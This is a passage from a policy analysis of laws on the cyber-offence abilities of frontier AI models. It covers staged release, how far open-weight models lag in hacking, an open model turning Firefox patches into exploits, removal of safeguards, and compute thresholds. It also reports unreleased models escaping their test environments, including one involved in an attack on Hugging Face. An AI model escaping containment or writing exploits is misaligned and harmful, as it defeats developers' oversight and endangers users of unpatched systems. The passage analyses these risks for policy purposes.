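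So far there is little sign that general release has harmed the public. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the group's polls with Ipsos in June and September 2026 showed no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident since the launch of Fable 5. This evidence is reassuring but limited, because the polls cover only a few months and people can't report undetected intrusions at their bank or hospital.

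Early access also has a less obvious weakness, because attackers can use a repair to find the flaw it fixes. Epoch AI's October report *Open-weight models* describes how GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the update. It did this for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A head start for defenders is worth much less if the repairs are then public for days before users receive them.

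A government deciding whether to require restricted release would want to know, for a large sample of flaws, when a defender found each one, when the repair reached most users, and when the first attack came. A few months of early access would be worth enforcing if repairs usually arrived before models without restrictions could find the same flaws. Otherwise, the money would be better spent on distributing repairs. Running Mythos and an older model on the same code with the same budget would also show how much defenders lose by waiting.

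### Open weights, foreign developers and unreleased models

The AI Security Institute (AISI) considers releasing the weights of a model that is good at hacking to be a persistent and irreversible risk, because nobody can recall them once they are published. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that users can also remove the safeguards.

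According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the institute found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, compared with six to ten months earlier. Epoch AI's figure in October was six to seven months. At the institute's February estimate that hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means that the closed models are ahead by a factor of:

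2^(4 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 1.8 to 2^(7 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 2.8

Closed models could then handle hacking tasks about two or three times as long, a real but temporary advantage. Uren therefore argues that keeping dangerous models from criminals is an "unwinnable battle". He thinks governments should prepare for anyone being able to run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and should put their effort into securing networks.

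This is the most serious objection to any law on cyber offence by frontier models, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Uren suggests. A half-year delay is valuable if defenders use it, and the institute sees the gap that way. His argument also concerns only misuse. Even if every criminal had a free hacking model, requiring OpenAI to seal its test environments would still make sense, because nobody else can do that.

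Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3's predecessor, to defend itself during the July attack, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both have a point, but Hugging Face is a technology company with unusually capable staff, so its experience is weak evidence of how a hospital would manage.

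Mondaq reads the state laws as covering any developer, including foreign ones, whose models are accessible to users in the three states. That includes practically every major developer in the world. But an attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese company with no staff or assets in the United States, and suing the company wouldn't remove model weights that people had already downloaded.

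Some of these models may not be covered. The largest Chinese model with a figure on Epoch AI's list, GLM-4-Plus, used about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but well below the 10^26 set by the three state laws. Epoch AI now ranks its successor, GLM-5.3, as the best open-weight model at hacking. If GLM-5.3 used less than 10^26 operations, the state laws would not cover it, however well it hacks. A capability threshold would bring such a model within the legal definition but would not solve the problem of enforcement.

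The law can more easily reach models that a company keeps to itself, because the company is often American and has a lot to lose. These models also include some of the most dangerous, since a developer has its strongest model before anyone else does and often tests it with the safeguards off. The argument against regulating them is that researchers need freedom and most experimental versions never threaten anyone. The EU's research exemption reflects this view, and it would be unreasonable to require a full report on every version that a company trains and discards.

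The July attack on Hugging Face weakened that case considerably, because one of the models involved was an unreleased prototype. The California Report points out that a duty is hard to impose before anyone can know that it applies. A duty to contain a model has to begin before the first hacking test, so compute has an advantage over tested ability here. Legislators could use compute to decide who must secure and monitor their test environments, and test results to decide what a company must do before release.

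Better records of attacks and escapes would show how much a law could achieve. If investigators found that criminals mostly use closed models, as the man in Addis Ababa did, rules for a few large companies would prevent much harm. If most criminals had moved to open models, Uren would be largely right about misuse. Officials would also need to know how often unreleased models escape their test environments, including when no harm results. Companies have little reason to publish such near misses. American aviation has the same problem, which NASA addresses by collecting confidential safety reports for the aviation regulator.
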